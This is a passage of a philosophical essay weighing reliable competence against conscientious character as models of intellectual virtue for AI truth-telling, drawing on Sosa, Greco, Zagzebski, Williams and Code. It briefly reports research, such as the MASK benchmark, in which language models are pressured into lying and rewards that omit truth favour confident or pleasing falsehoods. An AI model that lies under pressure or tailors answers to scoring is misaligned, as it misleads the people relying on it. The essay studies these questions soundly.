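# Reliable Competence or Conscientious Character: Two Models of Intellectual Virtue for AI Truth-Telling

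## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Virtue epistemology is a family of theories that explain knowledge and good inquiry by the qualities of the knower. Philosophers began to develop it in the early 1980s, with human beings in mind. Millions of people now put factual questions to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude. This raises a question the theory's founders had little reason to ask, which is whether anything else about a machine matters if it gives true answers.

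Suppose a patient has a prescription for one drug and has just bought another over the counter. She asks a language model whether she can take them together. The model answers that she should not, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The answer is correct, and she does not take the second drug.

The patient got a true answer, but the model presumably also has to get questions of this kind right reliably. If it answered "no" to every question about combining drugs, its reply to her would still be true, but she would be unwise to count on the next one. It is much harder to say whether reliability is enough. A good pharmacist giving the same answer would also care whether it was true, look it up if she had doubts, and be ashamed to learn that she had misled someone. Perhaps the patient gains something from that concern, or perhaps it only makes the pharmacist a more admirable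 person and the patient could do just as well without it.

The pharmacist offers testimony, which means telling someone something so that they may come to believe it on the speaker's word. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or the capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on what scientists, journalists and other experts tell them. The patient cannot test the drug herself, so she has to rely on the pharmacist's word and, with luck, some idea of what sort of speaker the pharmacist is.

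### From beliefs to knowers

Virtue epistemology shares this interest in the speaker as well as the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes two tendencies in the field. Virtue epistemologists treat the theory of knowledge as normative, meaning that it studies how people ought to form beliefs as well as how they do. They also evaluate thinkers and communities first, and then particular beliefs. This approach is modelled on virtue ethics, which explains what is good or bad about an action by the traits behind it, such as kindness or spite. Virtue epistemologists likewise explain what is good or bad about a belief by what produced it, such as excellent eyesight or hastiness.

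This reverses a familiar order of explanation. An older version of the same article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* (1999), illustrates the reversal with justified belief. An evidentialist defines evidence without mentioning the believer, then defines a justified belief as one that the evidence supports, and finally defines intellectual virtue as the habit of believing what the evidence supports. A virtue epistemologist starts with intellectual virtue and calls a belief justified when it manifests one of the virtues. In the pharmacist's case, the evidentialist starts from the studies on the two drugs, while the virtue epistemologist starts from the qualities that led her to her belief.

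The answer depends on what counts as an intellectual virtue, and philosophers disagree about that. Virtue reliabilists, such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco, hold that it is a stable competence that reliably yields truth in a given field and under given conditions. Good memory is a standard example. Virtue responsibilists, such as Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski, hold that it is an admirable character trait rooted in a motive for truth or understanding. A standard example is conscientiousness, the trait of trying carefully to reach truth and avoid error.

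In people, reliable competence and conscientious character mostly go together. Careful and fair-minded inquirers ordinarily get more things right than careless ones, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* suggests that the most plausible reliabilism would count many such character traits among its own virtues. A language model, however, might have the competence without the character. If it answered drug questions as dependably as a pharmacist but cared about nothing, reliabilists and responsibilists would have to judge it differently.

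But neither camp has said much about speaking. In 2002 Jason Kawall complained that virtue epistemologists of all kinds attend to qualities that improve a thinker's own beliefs and neglect those, such as honesty, that help other people know things; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint. The patient's difficulty is with someone else's honesty and competence, so an account of how to believe well covers only part of it.

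### Accuracy and Sincerity

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) supplies a useful pair of terms. He imagines a simple society, a "State of Nature", whose members need to pool what they know. At any moment, some of them are better placed than others to see a given thing. The group needs those members to form a correct belief about it and pass that belief on. They won't always pass it on, because people can reflect on whether to speak and sometimes have reason to keep quiet or deceive. For example, a hunter who has found prey may prefer to save it for his family.

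So the group has an interest in encouraging two kinds of disposition, which Williams calls Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy leads people to take care in acquiring true beliefs, and Sincerity leads them to say what they actually believe.

Williams insists that accuracy and sincerity are virtues, and more than dispositions to pick up and send out good information. He expressly distinguishes his informants from an artificial satellite, which gathers and transmits information reliably or unreliably. People decide how much effort a question is worth. They also have to overcome obstacles, both in the world, where facts can be hard to find, and in themselves, such as laziness, wishful thinking and self-deception. To be sincere, they likewise have to resist motives for concealment. If resistance to temptation is part of what makes these qualities virtues, then a speaker with nothing to resist seems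 unable to have them, however good its answers are. A reliabilist might well reply that freedom from temptation is a reason to trust a speaker.

Accuracy doesn't fit neatly under either conception of virtue. Williams includes in it both the inquirer's will, meaning the care and honesty with which she inquires, and her methods, which have to be of a kind that leads to true beliefs. An inquirer can have one without the other. An essay on Williams's book in The New York Review of Books argues that someone can respect all the evidence and still end up with a false belief, as when the man holding the smoking gun turns out to be innocent, without being open to fair criticism. Nor is there any merit in being sure of winning the lottery and then winning it. The essay concludes that our duty is to respect the evidence, and that we have no further duty to truth. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, a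 dissertation on Williams, argues instead that virtue is a success term, and that a courageous man is one who faces the enemy, not one who merely tries to. Accuracy looks much like conscientiousness on the essay's reading, while on Pocius's it also requires competence.

Whichever reading is right, a person can fail at Accuracy or Sincerity without failing at the other. The New York Review essay gives the example of a cigarette company executive. He may know that his product is harmful and refuse to admit it, which is a failure of Sincerity. Or he may sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence, which is a failure of Accuracy. Smokers who listen to him are equally badly off in both cases.

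### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and abstention

Williams uses "truthfulness" for the quality of a person who has both virtues. Researchers on AI generally use the word more narrowly, following a distinction that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021. As *Representation Engineering* (2023) restates it, a truthful model avoids asserting what is false, and an honest model asserts what it thinks is true. An honest model can therefore say something false if its belief is false. Truthfulness in this sense is a property of what a speaker says, which makes the usage more convenient for a machine, because one can check an answer about two drugs without first deciding whether the machine has a character.

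The two properties combine in four ways. Suppose that the patient's drugs really are dangerous together and that she asks a pharmacist.

| The pharmacist believes | The pharmacist says | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are dangerous together | They are dangerous together | Yes | Yes |
| They are safe together | They are safe together | Yes | No |
| They are dangerous together | They are safe together | No | No |
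| They are safe together | They are dangerous together | No | Yes |

The bottom row is odd but possible. A pharmacist who has the facts wrong and lies about what she believes can give the patient a true and perhaps life-saving answer. A true statement by itself is therefore weak evidence of either Accuracy or Sincerity.

Tests of language models can separate the two in much the same way. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt to draw out what a model believes and another to pressure it to lie. It counts a lie if the model's statement under pressure differs from its belief. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which is some reason to doubt that models become honest just by becoming more knowledgeable.

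Evans and colleagues held that truthfulness matters more than honesty for AI, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The patient's case seems to support them, since she wants facts about the drugs and is interested in the model's opinions only as a way to get those facts. But the review gives two reasons to consider honesty as well. First, truth can be hard to judge, because some statements are vague and there is no consensus on others. "Safe together", for example, is rather vague because it doesn't specify the dose or the person. Second, honesty bears on a common failure of these systems, which is giving confident answers without the knowledge or evidence to support them.

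That failure concerns confidence as much as belief, so we need a third notion, calibration. A speaker is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are true. Calibration does not guarantee knowledge. A model that is right about drug interactions six times in ten, and reports 60 percent confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated but wrong too often to replace a pharmacist, although the reported confidence would at least let a patient know to ask someone else.

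Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. It protects a speaker from falsehood, but a model that abstained on every medical question would never help a patient. Abstention is not a form of lying, and MASK records evasive replies separately from lies. Abstaining well takes some skill. Sosa has argued that suspending judgment when the evidence is inconclusive can manifest a distinct competence, the ability to recognize when one is not in a position to know.

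Many researchers use the single word "honesty" for several of these notions. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites one definition that includes truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. It finds that the most widely accepted definitions come down to self-knowledge and self-expression, meaning that the model recognizes what it knows and does not know, and expresses it. The broad usage is not wrong, but we need to ask whether a language model could have some of these properties and lack the rest, and using one word for all of them makes that hard to ask.

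### How a language model comes to answer

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *The persona selection model* that developers "grow" an AI assistant instead of programming it like ordinary software. Nobody writes the answer about the two drugs into the program. In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. After each prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text's actual continuation more probable. By the end, the parameters store a great deal of information about the world, which the model can use to answer questions.

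To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers also try to shape the model's personality. In a 2024 passage quoted in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic says it added "character training" with Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, expresses the wish that Claude be honest, thoughtful and caring about the world, but this does not establish that the training produced those traits.

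Does the finished model believe that the drugs interact? Text about medicines includes both careful leaflets and mistaken posts, and a good predictor has to be able to continue either. A model's ability to produce a sentence is therefore poor evidence that it believes the sentence. Giving the same answer however the patient words her question is better evidence, and MASK tests for roughly this kind of consistency. Some scholars, as Marchal and colleagues note, deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. That view would be awkward for Honesty and Sincerity, which both consist in matching one's words to one's beliefs, because a speaker with no beliefs could be neither honest nor dishonest. And if testimony requires a speaker who means to inform, the model's answer to the patient was not testimony.

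The model's aims are also hard to infer from its training. Training favors true answers about drugs if the people scoring them check a reliable source. If the scorers go by tone and apparent helpfulness, training favors those qualities, and favors truth only to the extent that the scorers notice errors. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes much of what is wrong with how models assert things to rewards that leave out truth. Rewarding truth would presumably improve the answers, but it would not show whether the model had acquired a concern for truth or only a habit of producing what scores well.

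It is not obvious whose character is at issue. According to Anthropic's account of persona selection, we can think of a language model as simulating a character, "the Assistant", whose traits strongly influence how the system behaves. The patient might then be dealing with the network or with the character, and the two may have different traits. An actor can play a conscientious pharmacist without being conscientious, and will still give correct medical advice if the script is good.

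One response is to look at what the model does and set aside what it is. Marchal and colleagues do this when they define an epistemic AI agent as something that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shapes what people know. They add, in line with reliabilism, that a system need not understand truth for its outputs to be justified, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. *The Polite Liar* similarly treats virtues as functional dispositions in a model's output, not as psychological traits. These are steps toward a functional account, on which a trait or motive is whatever plays the right causal and behavioral role, regardless of what it is made of or feels like. Reliabilists can accept such an account of competence fairly easily. It is harder for responsibilists, who would first have to specify what a motive for truth does in a speaker besides making its answers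 true.

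## Intellectual virtue as a reliable competence

Virtue reliabilists start from how often a speaker gets things right, so they do not have to settle what the speaker cares about. This focus on reliability is older than virtue epistemology. In its simplest form, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields mostly true beliefs. Seeing and remembering are such processes, unlike wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells an example by the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which two bird-watchers see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch and both correctly believe that it is one. The expert matches what he sees to what he remembers about the species, while the novice jumps to the conclusion out of excitement. Only the expert's belief is justified, and a reliabilist can explain why, since the expert's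 method would usually give the right answer and the novice's would not.

In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Ernest Sosa moves the emphasis from the process to the person, partly because some knowledge does not seem to come from a process. A thinker who grasps that she exists now cannot be wrong, and nothing needs to have happened beforehand for her to be right. It seems better to credit her with a power to get such things right than to look for a procedure she followed.

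### The definition and its variables

Sosa defines an intellectual virtue as a competence that would make a person mostly right, and seldom wrong, about propositions in a field, F, when she is in suitable conditions, C. A fuller version adds that she would most likely be right about any proposition in F toward which she stood in conditions C, because she has a certain inner nature, I, and is in a certain environment, E.

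His example is ordinary eyesight. The inner nature includes good eyes and a working brain and nervous system. The environment is the surface of the earth, within the range of variation that people have lived with. The field covers the colors and shapes of things in front of the viewer, up to a certain level of complexity. It includes whether something is green or square, but not whether it is chartreuse or has a thousand sides. The conditions are good light, arm's length and an unobstructed view.

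The field matters because people are competent about some things and not about others that look much the same. Turri, in *Sosa's bi-level virtue epistemology*, describes a comparison that Sosa often uses. A person glances at a well-lit white triangle on a black background and believes that it is a triangle. Then she glances at a white dodecahedron, which has twelve faces, and believes that it is a dodecahedron. Both beliefs fit her experience equally well. But only the belief about the triangle is justified, because most people can recognize a triangle at a glance but would have to count the faces to recognize a dodecahedron.

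Whether an error counts as a failure of competence depends on both conditions and environment. Misjudging a color in the dark does not show that a person has poor eyesight. An unsuitable environment can also cause errors that do not reflect a lack of competence, and on a larger scale. Suppose an evil demon gives someone exactly our experiences while making nearly all of her beliefs about her surroundings false. Her beliefs seem as reasonable as ours, but a simple reliabilist would have to call them unjustified because they are nearly always wrong in her world. Sosa answers that competence is relative to an environment, and that a person can keep it when she leaves the environment it suits. The demon's victim would form mostly true beliefs on earth, so her beliefs are justified relative to our environment, but she lacks knowledge because of where she is.

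Almost any inner nature will do, as long as it produces the competence. A ball and a cylinder both roll down a slope, for different reasons, and Sosa allows that Martians might have sight even if their eyes worked on different principles from ours. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a language model could have a competence for telling the truth.

We can describe the pharmacist in the same terms. Her inner nature includes her memory and training. The field is interactions between common drugs. The conditions are that she knows which drugs and doses the patient is taking, and the environment is one where the labels match the contents. If someone had switched the labels, a wrong answer would not show that she was incompetent.

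The definition does not say how broadly to draw the field. Suppose the pharmacist is right about 99 percent of interactions between common drugs and 70 percent of those involving rare cancer drugs. Whether she is reliable about drug interactions depends on how one groups the questions, which is a form of what philosophers call the generality problem. Sosa's proposal rules out some artificially narrow competences by requiring that a person not be grossly defective, compared with a relevant group (normally human beings), in her rate of success, the breadth of her field and environment, or how often suitable conditions arise. Someone who could identify only one species in one tree would fail that test. But the test may not settle how broadly to draw the pharmacist's field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earl Conee and Feldman doubt that reliabilists can find a principled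 way to draw such lines, while Juan Comesaña replies that any adequate theory of justification has the same trouble, because it has to explain what it is to base a belief on something.

### The archer

A competent person can still be right by luck. Sartori (2015), in *Epistemic Virtues and their Limits*, gives the example of someone who reads 10:00 on a watch that has normally been accurate. The watch is malfunctioning, but it happens to be ten o'clock. Their belief is true and they formed it sensibly, yet they do not know the time. Philosophers call such cases Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

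Sosa's later work deals with such cases by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back into the bullseye. Her shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target due to the wind rather than her skill. A belief is likewise accurate if it is true, adroit if it manifests a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, so the man with the faulty watch does not know the time.

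A shot can be apt even if it could easily have missed. Turri describes an archer who hits the bullseye through skill, but who avoided being drugged before the competition only by luck. The hit is still to her credit. Sosa had earlier required that knowledge be safe, meaning roughly that the belief could not easily have been false, but he dropped the requirement once he had this model. On this view, a pharmacist who was nearly too ill to come to work can know as much as one who was never in danger of missing her shift.

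In the interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), Sosa divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. An archer may have the skill but be too tired (shape), or be alert but have too little light (situation). The division helps describe failures, because a person who gives a wrong answer when exhausted may still have the skill.

The model applies to anything with an aim, and the aim need not be an intention. Turri's examples include a heartbeat as well as ballet dancing. If beliefs can aim at truth as a heart aims at pumping blood, then a reliabilist can do without a truth motive. However, Turri notes that by 2011 Sosa had made the requirement somewhat stronger, holding that a belief is apt in the relevant sense only if it belongs to an endeavor to attain truth. An endeavor sounds more like trying to do something than like a heart beating, so it is not entirely clear how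 little an agent could care about truth and still have knowledge on Sosa's terms.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

On Sosa's account, animal knowledge requires only apt belief, so a knower can have it without understanding her own competence. Sosa imagines a creature that responds to nearby food almost like a thermometer. It is just sophisticated enough to have beliefs, but it cannot explain what it senses or relate it to anything else. He is willing to credit such a creature, which might be an infant or a higher animal, with some intellectual virtue, because a knower can have some merits without having them all. Its true beliefs about food can therefore be animal knowledge.

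Reflective knowledge requires that a belief be apt and also fit coherently into the believer's perspective on how she came by it. The pharmacist has reflective knowledge that the two drugs are dangerous together if she also has good reason to think that her training makes her reliable about drugs like these. The perspective can be more or less detailed. As Turri explains, Sosa allows people to build it with perception, testimony and ordinary research, so it need not come from introspection.

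In an interview with Marshall in *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa gives a reason for ranking reflective knowledge higher. Diana, his archer, takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. She hits the target through exceptional skill, so the shot is apt, but it was a poor shot to choose. An expert is in much the same position when she answers a question without noticing that it is at the very edge of her competence. If she is right, she deserves credit for the correct answer, but perhaps not for deciding to give one.

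Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argues that the distinction cannot serve the purpose Sosa gives it, and even *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, a book defending the distinction, concedes that few have accepted it. One worry is that a perspective on one's own reliability is only as good as the faculties that produced it, so we might need a further perspective on those faculties, and so on without end. Sosa answers that a competently formed and coherent view of one's own faculties is enough, without a further view to certify it.

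### Greco's account

John Greco reaches a similar account of knowledge by asking what explains a person's success. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone knows something if she believes the truth about it because she believes out of intellectual virtue. Her belief must come from one or more of her reliable abilities, and her ability must be a necessary and salient part of the explanation of why she has a true belief. Greco also includes a condition about motivation, which belongs with the next section.

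"Salient" matters because many things help to explain any success. An investigator explaining a house fire mentions the faulty wiring and not the oxygen, although the house could not have burned without it. In an ordinary case, the salient explanation for the pharmacist's right answer is her knowledge of drugs, while for the man with the faulty watch it is coincidence. On this account, calling someone a knower means giving her credit for getting it right.

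There is no obvious way to measure how much of a success is due to the knower. Suppose the pharmacist remembers half of what she needs and looks up the other half in a database. Her success is due partly to her own ability and partly to the people who compiled the database, and it is hard to say how large her part has to be. *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023) reports that Greco gave up this version of his view partly because nobody could supply such a measure. That version also could not handle "fake barn" cases, in which a driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing barn fronts. His good eyesight seems to explain why he is right, just as it would anywhere else, but many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, because any of the others would have fooled him. The paper argues that Greco could have kept the core idea by replacing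 the causal notion of explanation with an abductive one, which concerns what best accounts for the facts.

Sosa's treatment of the archer suggests a different response, which is to accept that the driver knows. Like the archer who was nearly drugged, the driver was lucky to be in a position to succeed, but he then succeeded through skill.

### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

If reliability is what matters, a person could know something through a source that makes no sense to him. Laurence BonJour argued against this in 1980 with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against either the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but no image or feeling comes with it.

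Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp is a similar case. A surgeon has implanted a tiny device in Truetemp's head without telling him. It measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, accepts this without wondering why, and has never checked such a thought against a thermometer.

BonJour denied that Norman's belief was justified, and Lehrer denied that Truetemp knew the temperature. Many people agree with them. Yet Norman and Truetemp both seem to satisfy Sosa's basic definition of competence. Something in their inner nature makes them right about a certain field in easily specified conditions, and would continue to do so. If they lack knowledge, then knowledge requires more than reliability.

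One reply is that Norman has reason to doubt himself. Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief loses its justification if the believer could have used another reliable process that would have led him to drop it. An ordinary adult who noticed an unexplained conviction about the President would presumably consider where it came from. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it isn't clear how this helps. BonJour stipulated that Norman had no evidence either way, so it isn't obvious which process would have changed his mind.

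Jack Lyons suggests that we are bothered by the history of Norman's clairvoyance. We tend to assume that he acquired it suddenly, say through an encounter with radioactive waste. Lyons holds that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. He describes Nyrmoon, an alien whose whole species detects faint energy signals from distant events. Nyrmoon has never reflected on this ability, but his beliefs seem about as reasonable as those we form by looking out of a window. If that is right, clairvoyance in itself is not what makes Norman's belief seem unjustified.

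Greco's answer is that a disposition counts as a person's own ability only if it is integrated into his cognitive character, meaning that it works together with his other ways of forming and correcting beliefs. Eyesight is integrated in this way, since people distrust their eyes in fog, reach out to touch what looks odd, and reject an apparent sighting of a friend they know is abroad. Truetemp's device produces thoughts without this integration. On this view, Truetemp is right about the temperature because of the surgeon's skill rather than his own ability.

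Integration also seems to explain what would change over time. If Truetemp lived with the device for years, learned that it misled him when he had a fever, and stopped believing it whenever he saw ice on a warm day, we would be more inclined to call the ability his. But Norman's clairvoyance is already perfectly reliable, so integrating it with his other faculties could not make it more so. A reliabilist who demands integration is therefore asking for something besides reliability, and needs to explain why it matters. Greco can say that integration makes the success the person's own, but this will satisfy only those who already think that knowledge is a matter of credit.

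Sosa can grant that Norman and Truetemp may have animal knowledge and explain our unease by their lack of reflective knowledge, since neither has any perspective on the source of his belief. This fits the cases well and also explains why an infant's trust in its eyes does not bother us, since we do not expect reflective knowledge from infants. Still, the distinction will not persuade someone who shares Lehrer's judgment that Truetemp does not know the temperature in any sense.

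Goldman later offered a reason to discount the judgment itself. He suggested that people carry mental lists of belief-forming processes they approve or disapprove of, based on how well those processes have worked in the actual world. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's disapproved list, such as extrasensory perception, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when told that his power never fails. This is plausible as psychology, but it works less well for Truetemp, because his belief comes from a thermometer.

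A neighbor who had checked Truetemp's remarks against a thermometer for a month would be sensible to consult him before going out, whether or not Truetemp himself knows the temperature. The objection concerns whether a reliable source gives knowledge to the person who has it, and leaves open whether other people can rely on it.

### The espresso machine

Linda Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, raises a different difficulty. Even if reliability were enough for knowledge, it might not make knowledge worth more than a true belief. The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates observes that a traveler with a true belief about the way to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows it. Most philosophers nonetheless think knowledge is better, and Zagzebski argues that reliabilists cannot explain why.

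1. A reliable source is good only because what it produces is good. A reliable espresso maker is good because espresso is good, whereas a faucet that reliably drips is not good at all.
2. If a cup of espresso tastes good, it is no better for having come from a reliable machine.
3. A true belief stands to its source as the espresso stands to the machine.
4. So a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source.
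5. According to reliabilism, what knowledge adds to true belief is a reliable source.
6. So, if reliabilism is correct, knowledge is no better than true belief.
7. But knowledge is better than true belief, so reliabilism is not correct.

*The Value of Knowledge* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, points out that the argument has a gap, because a thing's origins sometimes do add to its value. A book may be worth more because it came off a Gutenberg press, and people prize Princess Diana's dress because she owned it. To rule this out for beliefs, Zagzebski needs a further premise, veritism, which holds that only having true beliefs and avoiding false ones matter for their own sake in inquiry. Many reliabilists accept veritism, which is why the argument worries them, but they could give it up and remain reliabilists. True beliefs from a reliable source might then be valuable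 in themselves partly because of where they came from. These reliabilists would still have to explain why reliability adds value when most facts about a thing's origins do not.

Sosa and Greco answer that knowledge is success through skill, which is better than lucky success, as an archer's skillful shot is better than a lucky hit. Zagzebski thinks that credit makes no difference if we regard a belief as a person's product, just as coffee tastes no better because the machine gets credit for it. She concludes that knowing must be related to the knower as an act is to an agent, so that it can derive value from the agent's motive. But the archery comparison already treats belief as a performance, and we judge performances partly by the skill they show. A reliabilist who accepts that comparison can therefore reject the coffee analogy without appealing to motives. Whether the comparison is justified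 depends on whether believing is something people do, which is easier to accept of a pharmacist working through a hard case than of someone who sees a barn.

### The next cup

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, try to answer the argument using the same coffee machine example. They grant that today's espresso is no better because it came from a reliable machine. But if the machine is reliable and remains available, tomorrow's espresso will probably be good too. Similarly, a person who has a true belief from a reliable source is more likely to have further true beliefs of the same kind.

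Suppose two drivers going to Larissa must choose correctly at three junctions. The first driver's navigation system is right 95 percent of the time, and the second's is right 60 percent of the time. Both systems give the right direction at the first junction. After a true belief from the better system, the probability that the next direction is correct is 0.95, compared with 0.6 after a true belief from the worse one. The gap widens over two junctions because, if the errors are independent, the first driver has a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, of getting correct directions at both, while the second has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Both drivers have a true belief about the first turn, but most people would rather have the more reliable system.

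This benefit depends on four facts about the world that Goldman and Olsson list. Similar problems must recur, the same method must be available when they do, the person must be likely to use it again, and it must remain reliable. If there is only an even chance that a driver will need another direction and use the same system to get it, the advantage of the better system on that turn falls from 0.35 to 0.175. If he sells the car at the first junction, the advantage disappears. Goldman and Olsson therefore accept that knowledge is normally but not always more valuable than true belief. They compare this claim to "birds fly", which is a fair generalization even though birds covered in oil do not fly.

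Jonathan Kvanvig argues that being likely to be true adds no value to a belief that is already true. In his example, someone who wants chocolate finds two accurate web pages, one listing places that sell it and the other listing places that are likely to sell it. A list of places that both sell chocolate and are likely to sell it would be no better than the plain list of places that sell it. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, replies that this overlooks the future, since a person who found chocolate through a reliable website can use that website again.

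A harder objection is that Goldman and Olsson attribute the value to the wrong thing. Zagzebski argued that a good machine doesn't improve the coffee, even if the machine is worth having. The Harvard handout gives the example of a cup of coffee five feet from a Vermeer. The cup and the painting together are worth more than the cup alone, but the painting doesn't make the coffee more valuable. Goldman and Olsson can reply that knowledge is the combination of a true belief and its source. That reply seems fair, since reliabilists define knowledge this way, but Goldman and Olsson would then be agreeing with Zagzebski about the belief itself.

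Raising the probability of something good is not obviously good in itself. An ATM receipt showing a balance of a million dollars makes it more likely that one has a million dollars, but the receipt itself is not worth much. Olsson accepts that the value in question is indirect in this way. He calls it indicator value and compares it to the value of a medical test result that shows a patient to be healthy. He thinks knowledge has another advantage, because a person is more likely to keep a true belief that she acquired reliably, and this helps her when she has to act on it over a long period. The handout includes the related suggestion that a lasting true belief helps bring about other true beliefs. In both cases the belief itself has useful effects, unlike the ATM receipt.

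A reliable source that happens to be wrong seems to promise as many true beliefs in the future as one that happens to be right, which might suggest that the truth of the present belief makes no difference. Olsson gives two reasons to think it does. A driver whose navigation system leads him into a dead end may stop using it, and a true belief has value of its own in addition to whatever it indicates.

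Joachim Horvath's objection concerns people who have several ways of forming beliefs. Someone might know a fact because she saw it. If she had instead come to believe it unreliably, the most likely reason is that she had relied on another source that once, such as a bad informant, rather than that her eyes were failing. Her eyes would still be good, and her prospects for further true beliefs might be no worse. This looks like a real difficulty for claims about a person's knowledge in general, but less of one where a person depends on a single source and will go on doing so, as the drivers do.

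Goldman and Olsson's other reply, a psychological one, is that we begin by valuing reliable processes for the truths they produce and end up valuing them for themselves. They think something similar happens with good motives, which we admire even when they achieve nothing. It does not happen with everything useful, since nobody thinks headache relief is better because it came from aspirin. The Harvard handout calls the psychological reply hopeless because it would explain at best why we value knowledge more, not why knowledge is more valuable.

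The espresso argument is right that if the patient with the two drugs received a true answer, she was as safe today as she would have been with the same answer from a better source. But the argument assumes that the belief is true, and she had no guarantee of that when she asked. The source's reliability was her main reason to trust the answer, and it will matter again if she has another question next month, as she may well have.

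### Reliable character

The competences discussed so far have mostly been ones like eyesight and memory. A pharmacist also needs to be thorough, and a reliabilist has to decide whether thoroughness is the same kind of intellectual virtue. Jason Baehr has pressed Sosa on this question, and Sartori reports Sosa's answer. Some competences constitute knowledge when a person exercises them. When someone sees a vase of red roses on the table, her belief manifests her eyesight, and it is knowledge. Persistence and resourcefulness, which Sosa calls auxiliary virtues, can also lead reliably to the truth, but they normally do so by putting a person in a position to know. A persistent pharmacist may spend an hour finding the one study of a rare combination of drugs. On Sosa's view, her persistence helps her find the study, but her knowledge comes from her ability to read and understand it.

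Sartori agrees that knowledge does not require character. A careless person who looks at the roses knows that they are there, and children know plenty before they have developed much intellectual character. He adds that people probably could not acquire traits such as carefulness unless they already had some justified beliefs.

Baehr (2006), in *Character, Reliability, and Virtue Epistemology*, argues that character traits sometimes meet the reliabilist's own conditions for an intellectual virtue, which is any stable quality that makes a person reliable about a certain field in certain conditions. This matters most in difficult fields. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Baehr's later book, *The Inquiring Mind*, holds that inquirers in history, philosophy, psychology, religion and morality can reach the truth reliably only through virtuous personal effort. Two historians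 may have equally good eyesight, memory and powers of reasoning, but if one checks a second archive and the other stops at the first document that suits him, they will not be equally reliable. Because they differ in character, a reliabilist who ignores character misses part of what makes the better historian reliable.

Sosa could reply that checking the second archive is still only a way of getting into position. In *Character Virtues, Epistemic Agency, and Reflective Knowledge* (2015), Baehr urges him to treat such traits as contributing to knowledge, not merely enabling it. Greco's test seems to favor Baehr. The pharmacist was right about the rare combination when her colleagues were wrong, and the salient explanation is that she kept looking. It would be odd to cite her ability to read, since her colleagues can read too.

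It would not follow that character is necessary for all knowledge, and Baehr does not think it is. Nor would it follow that the pharmacist needs a love of truth, because on this argument thoroughness is a virtue because of its results. If she were thorough only from fear of being sued, but checked just as carefully and as often, a reliabilist would have the same reason to count her thoroughness as a virtue.

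## Intellectual virtue as a motivated trait of character

Suppose Nora is a pharmacist who is thorough only because she is afraid of being sued, and she is almost always right. Her colleague Ellen cares a great deal about getting the right answer and looks up whatever she doubts, but she has poor judgment about which studies to trust and is often wrong. A reliabilist would say that Nora has an intellectual virtue and that Ellen, at least about drugs, does not. Responsibilists start from what moves a person to inquire, so none of them would count Nora as virtuous. They disagree about Ellen because they disagree about how far a good motive can make up for bad results.

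### Code on epistemic responsibility

*Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology* (Axtell, 1997) describes Lorraine Code's *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987) as the first explicit version of virtue responsibilism. Code makes epistemic responsibility the chief intellectual virtue, from which others such as open-mindedness, honesty and integrity "radiate". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees intellectual virtue as an orientation toward the world, toward oneself as a seeker of knowledge, and toward other seekers. Part of this orientation is what she calls normative realism. People who have it believe they can find out how things really are, think this worth doing, and try to do justice to whatever they are studying.

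Code attributes virtues to people rather than to their faculties, because we hold people responsible for how they think. If Nora misreads a label, we could blame her for not putting on her glasses, but it would make no sense to blame her eyes.

Nora does not have the orientation that Code describes, since her concern is staying out of court. Ellen comes much closer. The orientation requires no particular rate of success, so Ellen could presumably be virtuous on Code's account despite her mistakes.

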